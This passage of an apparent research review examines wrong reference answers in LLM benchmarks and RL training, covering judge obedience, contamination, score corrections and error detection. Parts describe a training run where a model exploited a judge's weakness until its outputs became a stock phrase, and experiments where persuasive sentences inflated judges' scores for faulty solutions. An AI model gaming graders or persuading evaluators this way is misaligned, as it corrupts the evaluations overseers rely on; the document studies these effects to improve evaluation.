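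score = (1 − r) · a + r · m

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's references are wrong, and two models have accuracies of 95% and 90%. Each model matches a wrong reference 2% of the time.

Stronger model: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 85.7%

Weaker model: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 81.2%

Both scores are about 9 points too low, but the models are still ranked correctly. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.5 because the wrongly keyed questions no longer contribute to it.

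Suppose the weaker model has memorised half of the wrong references, perhaps because its training data included the answer key. With m at 50%, it scores 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 86.0% and overtakes the stronger model.

A less accurate model scores higher than a more accurate one when r times its lead in m is larger than (1 − r) times its deficit in a. If 10% of references are wrong, a model that trails by 5 points in a needs a lead of more than 45 points in m, while one that trails by 1 point needs more than 9. If 1% are wrong, which is close to the share that Vendrow and colleagues found in older benchmarks, even a model that trails by 1 point needs a lead of more than 99 points. Rankings are therefore most at risk on hard benchmarks with many wrong references, when the models are similar in accuracy.

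By the same formula, a model that answered every question correctly would score 1 − r, or 90% here, because it would never match a wrong reference. A model that scores 93% must match at least 30% of the wrong references, even if it gets everything else right. It may have memorised them, or it may have made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, such as the sign error in the triangle problem. If another model wrote the key, a model from the same family may well repeat its errors.

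### A judge that sometimes overrules

Let o be the share of wrong references that the judge overrules, grading by the facts instead, and let b be the model's true accuracy on the wrongly keyed questions. The score becomes:

score = (1 − r) · a + r · [(1 − o) · m + o · b]

The stronger model's b is 95%. The other model memorised half the wrong references, so it can be right only on the other half. With 90% accuracy on that half, its b is 45%.

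| Wrong references overruled | Stronger model | Weaker model with memorised errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| 20% | 87.6% | 85.9% |
| 40% | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 85.5% |

Every row uses the same model answers, but the stronger model's score varies by more than 9 points depending on the judge. A judge that overrules more than about 3% of the wrong references restores the correct ranking of the two models.

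Real judges can also reject both the true answer and the answer that repeats the wrong reference. In the swapped-reference experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, GPT-4o often did this, while GPT-5 accepted nearly every answer that matched the false reference. At the rates they measured on NQ-Open with random swaps, the stronger model would score about 86% under either judge, while the model with memorised errors would score 86.3% under GPT-5 and 82.7% under GPT-4o. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare on a benchmark with many wrong references, even if both judges make no mistakes when the reference is correct.

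### Scores before and after correction

The table gives the scores that Zhai and colleagues measured before and after their revision, averaged over five attempts per question. It shows accuracy in percent for all text-only questions, then accuracy and calibration error for the questions whose problem statement or final answer they revised.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
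|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 |

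The paper reports average gains of 7 to 10 points over eight models, and 30 to 40 points on questions with a faulty statement or answer. Its results table lists only seven models, with mean gains of 9.0 points overall and 34.4 on the faulty questions. DeepSeek V3.2's overall gain is 11.5 points in the table but 10.8 in the text, and several other figures differ by smaller amounts, so differences of less than a point between models mean little.

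The correction didn't change the ranking on the full set, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking went from a tie to 0.6 points apart. Some gaps narrowed; DeepSeek V3.2 trailed Qwen3-Max-Thinking by 5.1 points before the correction and 1.8 after it. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first, and DeepSeek V3.2 overtook Grok 4.1 Fast. The faulty key was good enough for ranking these models on the full set, but the scores it produced understated how much of the exam each model could solve.

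These gains come from correcting both questions and answers, so they don't isolate the harm done by wrong references. They were largest in physics and biology/medicine and smaller in chemistry and computer science, so the original key also distorted comparisons between subjects.

The revised questions seem to have been easier than the rest. GPT-5.2's scores imply an accuracy of about 40% on the unrevised questions, compared with 52.5% on the revised ones after correction. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures are about 24% and 43%. This could be because the exam kept only questions that leading models failed, so an easy question could get in if its reference was wrong. Other possible explanations are a bias in the corrections towards typical model answers, and the unverified items among the unrevised questions.

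Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A model that solves a problem correctly and reports 90% confidence looks badly overconfident if its answer is marked wrong because of a faulty reference answer. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell by 35 points while its accuracy rose by 38, and the two changes were similarly close in size for the other models. This suggests that the models' stated confidence barely moved and that most of their apparent overconfidence came from the faulty questions and answers. On the full set, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36.

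When Zhai and colleagues repaired a flawed problem statement, the models' average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points. A wrong reference answer does not affect the tested model's confidence, because the model never sees it.

### Agreement with errors as a sign of contamination

A model that matches wrong references unusually often may have seen them in training, a problem called contamination. To test for this, Land and Bikel compared how often each of 114 models chose the labelled answer on items that their statistical method had flagged as probably mislabelled. Six of the models were reward models, which score responses and often supply the reward in training.

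On benchmarks where a model picks the better response, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, while the other reward models agreed with 38%. Many of these items offer only two responses, so random guessing would match about half the labels. The other reward models scored lower because they usually preferred the response that the label wrongly rejected.

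Contamination is a plausible explanation for the high agreement, since the developers trained Skywork-Reward V2 on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference datasets, and the benchmarks draw on similar sources. The developers may also have chosen training data or model versions that did well on these benchmarks. A model might also apply the same flawed rule as the benchmark, such as preferring longer responses. Skywork hasn't released the training data for this version, so Land and Bikel could not look for the flagged items in it. They call the high agreement a screening signal, not proof. On factual multiple-choice questions, none of the reward models agreed with wrong labels more than other models did.

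The method also selects items on which strong models tend to reject the label, which partly explains why most models have low agreement with it. The evidence is how far one model differs from the others.

### Why statistical corrections don't remove the error

Researchers can correct a score for a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), use two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The corrected accuracy is:

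accuracy = (judged score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Estimating the two rates requires a calibration set, a sample of answers with both the judge's verdicts and true labels. If the labels come from the same answer key, an obedient judge agrees with all of them. Both rates then appear to be 100%, and the formula returns the judged score unchanged. The stronger model in the earlier example would still score 85.7% instead of 95%.

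The correction works for that model when the labels are based on the facts. The judge accepts 90% of the model's correct answers and rejects 96% of its incorrect ones, so the formula gives (0.857 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.90 − 1) = 95%.

The same error rates give the wrong correction for the model that memorised half the wrong references. They would raise its score from 86.0% to 95.3%, although only 85.5% of its answers are true. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Memorisation breaks that condition, because a judge that follows the key accepts a far larger share of the incorrect answers from a model that repeats the key's errors. The calibration set therefore needs answers from each model being compared, labelled by whether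 they are true.

### What a wrong reference rewards in training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers each training question several times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. A program usually makes the comparison and behaves like a fully obedient judge. A common training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer's reward with the others in its group:

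advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reference is wrong and none of the model's 16 answers match it. Every reward is 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. If one answer repeats the error in the reference, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. That answer has an advantage of 3.9 and the other 15, including any that are correct, have −0.26 each, so training pushes the model strongly towards the error.

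The harm in training therefore depends on m, as it does in scoring. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, gives an example in which the reference is the model's own most common answer. At the start of training, only 37% of these references were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Most of the model's wrong answers didn't match the wrong reference, so they correctly received no reward.

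### The early result and its re-examination

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that correct references were hardly necessary for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model specialised in mathematics. Training with correct references raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 points. The gain was 24.1 points when the model's own incorrect answers were used as references, and 21.4 points when rewards were assigned at random.

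Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the references that were supposed to be incorrect. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, compared the supposed errors with those lists using math-verify and a GPT-5 judge, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems whose references were very probably wrong.

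They trained the same model on this cleaned set, with math-verify as the grader. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower than after training on correct references on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC, another US school competition. Training this way worked no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box. The model also received an average reward 149% higher than with correct references, since the wrong references came from its own earlier errors and it could easily reproduce them.

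Zhu and Kang call the earlier finding invalid, but part of it still holds. A model trained with only wrong references did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. With several attempts, it did worse, by up to 6.1 points. This suggests that training made the model more consistent in form without widening the range of problems it could solve. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the baselines in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one with better prompts.

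Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a limit on the size of each update that can strengthen habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead says that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Contamination may also explain the gain. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

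*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt also matters. In its experiments, models received strings of random tokens as questions, and a coin toss decided whether their answers were rewarded. The results for OLMo, Qwen and Llama models differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt can thus bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce. None of these explanations shows that errors in the answer key are harmless, because they concern what a model can gain without any information about correctness.

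### How many wrong references training tolerates

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, varied the share of wrong references from 0 to 90%. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each corrupted question, they used the model's own most frequent wrong answer as the reference. The table compares their results with those of Zhu and Kang, who also tested lower error rates and a set of natural errors.

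| Experiment | Models | Wrong references | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10% to 100% | 1.5 points below clean data at 10%, 9.8 points at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters | 62%, from human annotators | 5.7 to 12.1 points below corrected data |
| Rahman and colleagues, mathematics and science | Qwen2.5 | 0% to 90% | Close to clean data up to 30%, gains persist up to 70% |
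| Rahman and colleagues, mathematics and science | Llama 3 | 0% to 90% | Close to clean data in most settings up to 30%, worse from 50% |
| Rahman and colleagues, graph puzzles | Qwen2.5 | 0% to 90% | Worse from 50% |

The two papers' results differ less than their descriptions suggest. Zhu and Kang found that any rate of error did some harm, while Rahman and colleagues describe their models as robust to moderate error, but a loss of a few points could be described either way. Rahman and colleagues also made their wrong references in much the same way as Shao and colleagues, so some of those references may have been correct. That would make the models look more tolerant of errors than they are.

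How well a model tolerates wrong references depends on what it learned before this training. Qwen2.5 tolerated them in mathematics and science, which its earlier training had covered well, but not on graph puzzles. The Llama model earned almost the same reward in mathematics at every error rate, a sign that it was memorising whatever the references contained. Rahman and colleagues found that its reasoning often didn't support its final answers. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on more mathematical text and worked reasoning, after which it could improve even when 70% of the references were wrong.

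Reference errors unrelated to the model's own mistakes should do less harm while enough correct references remain. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) tested this by adding or subtracting small numbers or changing signs in the references. Training still worked well with 60% of the references wrong. With 90% wrong, about 120 correct references remained, and the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. When Zhu and Kang replaced every reference with a random answer, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, because the model earned rewards only when its answers matched the references by chance.

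The database experiment is the closest to ordinary practice, because people made the errors by accident. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. A program ran each model's query and compared its result with the reference query's. The researchers tested the trained models on a corrected test set, so errors in the test answers cannot explain the difference.

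Adjusting the training algorithm has not worked as well as correcting the references. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the grader's error rates to correct the training updates, much as Lee, Zeng and colleagues correct a score. Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections with half the references wrong. Even when they supplied the true error rate, it did no better than the ordinary algorithm. The correction assumes that errors are unrelated to the question, but a wrong reference gives the same wrong reward every time the question comes up. Four other algorithms also ended 3 to 7 points below training on clean data.

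When a model keeps producing its own references, the damage can build up. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used the model's majority answer from several attempts as the reference. Accuracy improved at first, then fell rapidly as the model learned its own wrong answers and produced more wrong references. Leaving out the questions with wrong references stabilised training. This suggests a developer can benefit from removing suspect references even without knowing the right answers.

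### Training with a judge as the grader

None of these experiments measured what happens when an AI judge grades against a known share of wrong references. A judge that follows the wrong references should have the same effect as a grading program. GPT-4o often rejected both the true answer and the one matching the wrong reference. A judge that does this would do less damage in training than in scoring, because a group of answers with equal rewards produces no update. A judge that overrules the wrong reference would still reward the correct answer.

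Judges also make errors of their own, which can be worse than wrong references. A wrong reference rewards only one particular answer to one question, but a model may be able to exploit a judge's weakness on every question. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to accept responses that opened with a stock phrase. By the end of the run, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

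The evidence on training is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Most tasks were mathematical, and the contamination of Qwen2.5-Math casts doubt on any result that relies on its MATH-500 scores.

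## Can judges flag a reference that looks wrong?

Judges sometimes write in their reasoning that a reference is wrong, but grading scripts usually keep only the verdict. Researchers have reported more success finding bad references afterwards, by comparing many models' answers to the same question. One statistical method used answers from 114 models to flag 874 benchmark items, 81% of which were mislabelled or had no single best answer.

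### A judge that noticed

Krumdick and colleagues print one case in an appendix. GPT-4o was grading an answer by Phi-4 against the false reference that swaps the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account (IRA). It compared the two texts point by point and wrote that the reference described annuities as accounts for holding investments, which fits IRAs better, and wrongly called IRAs insurance products with no contribution limits. GPT-4o then marked the answer correct, although the prompt had described the reference as always correct.

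The researchers saw GPT-4o do this several times, but they give no count and never saw another judge do it. The example they print is also fairly easy, because the reference contradicts common knowledge on several points. A wrong figure in a lease calculation would give the judge only one error to notice.

In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o also wrote that the reference was wrong, and then rejected an answer that matched it. Someone who saw only the two verdicts would wrongly conclude that Phi-4's answer agreed with the reference and that the Mowgli answer didn't.

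### Where the doubt goes

The SimpleQA prompt asks for a single letter, so the judge has nowhere to write down a doubt. Krumdick and colleagues had their judges explain themselves before giving the verdict, and a person could find the annuity case only by reading those explanations.

Their human annotators, by contrast, could report such errors in a notes field. A developer could give a judge the same option by adding one field to its output.

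Land and Bikel wrote a prompt that asks a model to flag mislabelled items, though not while it is grading. GPT-5.4 receives a benchmark item with up to three explanations from strong models that chose the labelled answer, and up to three from strong models that chose the main alternative. It then replies that the item is mislabelled, correctly labelled or subjective (both answers are acceptable), or that it is unsure. When Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, they found that GPT-5.4 accurately detected many errors, but sometimes accepted a label when "subjective" would have been the better reply. They don't report how many errors it missed.

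Two rates would show how well a judge flags references. The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong references that it flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound references that it flags. Krumdick and colleagues didn't ask their judges for flags, so their results give neither rate. If r is the share of references that are wrong, the precision of the flags, meaning the share of them that are right, is:

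precision = r · h / (r · h + (1 − r) · f)

Suppose a judge flags 80% of wrong references and 5% of correct ones. If 20% of the references are wrong, 80% of its flags are right. If only 1% are wrong, 14% of its flags are right, and a reviewer would spend most of the time checking correct references. So the same judge could be useful on a hard benchmark with many errors but nearly useless on an older, cleaner one.

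Judges might also flag few of the wrong references. Judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, and a judge deciding whether the reference itself is correct has nothing to check it against either.

### Two judges, one set of answers

Ballon and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini as a judge with Omni-Judge, an open model that the makers of Omni-MATH trained to check answers against references. The team set aside problems unsuited to the usual grading, and five models from 2025 answered the remaining 4,181. The table shows each model's percent accuracy under each judge.

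| Model | Graded by Omni-Judge | Graded by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9 | 79.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro moved from third place to first when GPT-5 mini was the judge. For all five models, the two judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems.

Two judges can give a model similar scores and still disagree on many of its answers. GPT-5's two scores are only about one point apart, but the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers. Because the scores are so close, GPT-5 mini must have accepted about 190 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and rejected about 150 that Omni-Judge accepted.

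The mathematicians who examined 100 of these disagreements decided which judge was wrong by the mathematics, whatever the reference said. In 14 cases, the fault lay in the reference or the problem. Outside those cases, Omni-Judge was the one at fault 96.4% of the time, or in 81 cases out of 84. It usually failed to see that two expressions were equal, even when one was just an unsimplified fraction. Some comparisons were much harder. In one, the judge had to recognise that these two formulas always give the same number:

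⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1)

The brackets on the left mean rounding up. For n = 4, the left side is 20/3 rounded up to 7, and the right side is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7. The mathematicians used a group of five language models to help prove that the formulas agree for every n. GPT-5 mini had correctly accepted the answer.

The result reversed in the 14 cases with a faulty reference or problem, where GPT-5 mini was wrong in nine and Omni-Judge in five. GPT-5 mini compared expressions well and followed its instruction to treat the reference as correct, so it repeated the reference's errors. On the problem about pairs (m, n), where the reference left out valid pairs, Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's complete answer, but for the wrong reasons. A weak judge can therefore reach the right verdict by accident when the reference is wrong, and the verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge detected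 the error.

### Faults that neither judge reported

Ballon and colleagues also tested the judges on the 247 problems they had set aside. Sixty-one of these came with an image in the original contest, and most had lost it. For 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve the problem, and the researchers confirmed this. GPT-5 mini graded all 28 replies as incorrect, and Omni-Judge graded 27 as incorrect.

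Another 54 problems ask for an estimate and are scored by how close the estimate is. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 points out of 20, but the judge marked it wrong because it didn't equal the exact value in the reference. In one of the proof problems, the reference was a short phrase, and the judge rejected a response that contained a proof because its final answer didn't match that phrase.

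A faulty problem can also produce a false positive. One such problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular 2023 contest. Nobody could know the answer without the contest papers, but GPT-5 gave the reference answer and the judge accepted it. Ballon and colleagues take this as a sign that contest material may have leaked into the model's training data.

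The faults in these problems are mostly missing information or an unsuitable grading method, not a false reference. They should be easier to notice than a false reference, since the text may mention a figure that isn't there. In 28 cases the candidate pointed this out. But neither judge had an output for "this problem can't be graded". The verdicts show that such faults go unreported, but not whether GPT-5 mini could have detected them if asked. Ballon and colleagues recommend verdict formats that allow for abstention, uncertainty and partial credit.

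### Three possible causes of a mismatch

A judge gives the same verdict, "incorrect", whether the error is in the candidate answer, the reference or its own comparison of the two. A second judge can expose a faulty comparison, as GPT-5 mini did for Omni-Judge, but if both judges follow a false reference, they will agree with each other.

Other models' answers give better evidence about the reference. In one GSM8K problem about basketball, Sasha scores 14 points in the first game and Julie scores 4 fewer. In the second game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first. Sasha's total is 14 + (14 − 4 − 6) = 18, but the answer key says 14. A single model that answers 18 may have made a mistake, but if most strong models answer 18, the key is more likely to be wrong.

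### Confident disagreement

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on four datasets in which each item has a source text, a statement and a label for whether the source supports the statement. They used GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with four prompts. For every item, they averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each label. If the average favoured a different label from the dataset's, they flagged the item as suspect.

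One source text describes Hillary Clinton as the 2016 Democratic presidential nominee, and the statement is "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labelled this as unsupported, but the models gave the opposite label a 98% probability, and human experts agreed with the models.

Disagreement between the models and a dataset's label was, on its own, weak evidence that the label was wrong. In a sample of 160 items from each dataset, two authors relabelled every item on which the models and the dataset disagreed, without seeing either label. The dataset was wrong in 46% of the disagreements overall, ranging from 28% to 62% across datasets. When the models' confidence in the opposite label was above 95%, the dataset was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Adding more models and prompts also improved detection.

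These models are now old. If a yes-or-no label is wrong, the other must be right, so such labels are easier to check than free-text references, which can be wrong in many ways. The experts' labels were also somewhat uncertain, since the two experts agreed on only 76% of items before discussing their differences.

### Disagreement followed by human review

Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They expected models to disagree with the reference answer if it was wrong, and to disagree with each other as well if the question was badly written.

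This approach suits easy questions, where strong models rarely fail, so few questions need review. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model that Zhai and colleagues tested missed more than half the questions even after the corrections, so a person would have to inspect most of the exam.

Vendrow and colleagues report that on most of their fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from faulty questions or references, though they don't report what share of the inspected questions had a fault. The other errors were real mistakes, some of them very common. One question describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which turned out badly "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" means. The reference is the coffee, but most of the models, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answered the pen, so a majority vote would have replaced a correct reference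 with a wrong one.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. MMLU-Redux's experts had also checked 100 of the team's high-school mathematics questions. The two sets of corrections matched on all but one question, where an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one.

McGee, Smith and Cabrera set the opposite kind of threshold in *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026). They gave statistics exams to 15 models, ranging from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 to GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3. Before scoring the 73 multiple-choice questions, they reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. They found two errors, both in a 2011 high-school exam. One question asked which order of sampling methods matched a list of descriptions, and the key had the first two methods swapped. The other suspect questions were hard, depended on an image or needed a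 result from an earlier question. They don't report how many of these there were, so the precision is unknown.

A threshold this strict produces a short list but can miss wrong references. Suppose each of the 15 models has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong answer in the key, independently of the others. The chance that at most one of them does so is:

0.9¹⁵ + 15 · 0.1 · 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 55%

The rule would then miss about 45% of such errors, and more if the wrong answer were tempting, because more models would choose it.

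### Item response theory

Counting how many models got a question wrong gives every model equal weight. Item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, also accounts for which models got it wrong. Strong students should do better than weak ones on a sound exam question. If weak students often match the answer key and the best students rarely do, the examiner should check the key.

The method describes each question with a curve. For a model with ability θ, the probability of matching the key is:

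P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty, b, sets the ability at which the curve rises, and a sets its steepness. The floor, c, is the probability for a very weak model, which may be guessing. The ceiling, d, is the probability for an extremely strong one. On a correctly keyed question, the ceiling should be close to 1, even if the question is very hard. If the key is wrong, the ceiling should be close to 0, because a strong enough model would give the true answer.

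Land and Bikel estimated each model's ability mainly from questions on which stronger models did better, so that wrong keys wouldn't distort the scale. They then fitted each question's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the models' actual answers:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

The term ℓ is the average log probability that the curve gave to what each model did. It is never above 0, and a better fit brings it closer to 0. A positive Δℓ means the curve for a wrong key fits better, so the method flags the question.

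For example, suppose a question has two options, and the weaker half of the models match the key 50% of the time while the stronger half never do. A curve with a ceiling of 1 can't fall as ability rises, so its best fit is almost flat at the overall rate of 25%. This gives ℓ = 0.25 · ln 0.25 + 0.75 · ln 0.75, or about −0.56. A curve with a ceiling of 0 can fall from 50% to 0, which gives ℓ = 0.5 · ln 0.5, or about −0.35. Δℓ is then about 0.21, so the question is flagged.

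### How precise the flags were

The table compares this method with simpler ways of ranking the same items. The first column of figures excludes subjective items and shows the share of the 200 most suspicious items that were mislabelled. The second shows the share of the 874 most suspicious items that were either mislabelled or subjective.

| Ranking method | Top 200, mislabelled | Top 874, mislabelled or subjective |
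|---|---|---|
| Item response theory (Δℓ) | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| How often the ten strongest models missed the key | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| How often all models missed the key | 73.5% | 66.2% |

Most of the improvement over a plain count comes from giving more weight to strong models. A developer could get close to the best result just by checking where the ten strongest models reject the key.

Of the roughly 18,300 items that the method didn't flag, 3% were mislabelled or subjective. That is about 550 problem items, compared with about 700 that the method found, so by this estimate it missed around four in ten of them.

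It also excluded items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items can't help rank the models. On 27 of these, every model had rejected the key. Land and Bikel inspected those 27 by hand and classified 22 as mislabelled and five as subjective.

The precision figures come from GPT-5.4's labels, because about 20,000 items were too many for people to review. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing its answers left the ranking almost unchanged. This doesn't rule out a bias that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models. If they all give the same wrong answer, the method will flag the item and GPT-5.4 may wrongly confirm the flag.

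The method also needs many models. With 57 models, precision among the top 100 items fell only from 98% to 97%, but with 15 it was 85% and with seven, 71%. Few benchmark makers have stored item-by-item answers from dozens of models, although Land and Bikel have published theirs.

### When models share an error

All these methods depend on strong models being right more often than the key when the two disagree, and this can fail on hard questions. Land and Bikel's method flagged six items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes only those that two independent experts answered correctly. One asks which of four molecules has a certain symmetry, and the models' main alternative to the key was triisopropyl borate. Land and Bikel treat the six as false alarms. Weaker models seem to have guessed while stronger ones agreed on an attractive wrong option, which produces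 the same pattern as a wrong key. They didn't recheck the keys, so some of the six may be real errors.

A wrong reference can also go unnoticed when every model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, because nobody then has a reason to look at the question. Vendrow and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous question that all the models interpret the same way the key's writer did. Models that have memorised the key can hide its errors too, and Nahum and colleagues note that this would make their method find fewer of them.

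A wrong reference can also go unnoticed when no model can solve the problem. The models' answers will differ from the reference but probably also from each other, so the question looks very hard. Only a better solver could show that the reference is wrong. Land and Bikel point out that benchmark maintainers can repeat the analysis as stronger models arrive, which may reveal errors that today's models can't.

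Detection also depends on the judge in free-text benchmarks, because the judge decides whether an answer matches the reference. Land and Bikel's items all had fixed options, so a program could check this. A judge that follows a wrong reference will reject the correct answers of all the strong models, and that pattern will suggest the reference is wrong. If the judge instead overrules the reference and accepts those answers, the error will be harder to find and will stay in the key, unless the judge also flags it.

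## Should a judge follow a reference it believes to be wrong?

A judge that doubts a reference can follow it anyway, as Lee and colleagues recommend, or grade by the facts, the standard Ballon and colleagues applied to their judges. Which policy gives more correct verdicts depends on whether the judge or the answer key is right more often. The key is probably right more often on most benchmarks, but benchmark makers have options besides always following the reference or letting the judge overrule it freely.

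### The case for following the reference

Lee and colleagues argue mainly that a judge should follow its prompt. If the prompt defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference, a judge that applies its own knowledge is grading by a different definition. Some prompts are explicit about this, such as the one in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which includes the instruction "Do not re-solve the question or challenge the reference."

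They also point out that facts change after a judge's training and differ between regions. A judge trained in 2025 can't know who won an election in 2026, but the reference may be correct. References also go out of date, like the one that names China as the most populated country. This argument is therefore a reason to trust whichever source is newer, and a judge could better decide which to trust if the prompt gave the reference's date.

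Some datasets deliberately contain counterfactual answers. For example, a model might be given a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and asked where the tower is, to test whether it uses the passage. The reference, "Rome", is right given the passage, so a judge that marks "Paris" as correct has misread the question. A judge that sees the passage can work this out, so the example supports giving judges the full context as much as it supports having them follow the reference.

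Following the reference also keeps scores comparable. If judges may overrule references, replacing the judge also changes the standard. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied only the judge on problems from Humanity's Last Exam, in a test where models could question the judge for up to 20 turns. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% depending on the judge, though it beat the other two models with every judge. The experiment doesn't show how much of this range came from judges overruling references, but it led the researchers to use one fixed judge for their main results.

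### Can a candidate talk the judge round?

A judge allowed to overrule the reference has to decide whether the candidate's reasoning is better, and a persuasive candidate could mislead it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on 14 judges, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and several Llama and Qwen models. They had GPT-4o write faulty solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, then added persuasive sentences to copies of them, such as a claim that a mathematics expert had validated the answer. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5.

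Every judge gave some wrong solutions higher scores after persuasion. The most effective technique was to claim that the solution used reasoning the judge had approved before. With this claim, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for faulty solutions to AMC problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19, or 8%. GPT-4o's scores rose least, but still by up to 4.2%. Larger models were not much more resistant, and warnings in the prompt reduced the effect without removing it.

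These judges had no reference answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often persuasion would make a judge overrule one. A rise of 0.3 points on a five-point scale may also be too small to change a yes-or-no verdict. Giving the judge only the candidate's final answer would remove most of the opportunity for persuasion, but it would also remove any argument that exposes an error in the reference.

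### The case for following the facts

People read a benchmark score as the share of questions a model answered correctly. But when a reference is wrong, a judge that always follows the reference penalizes models for answering correctly.

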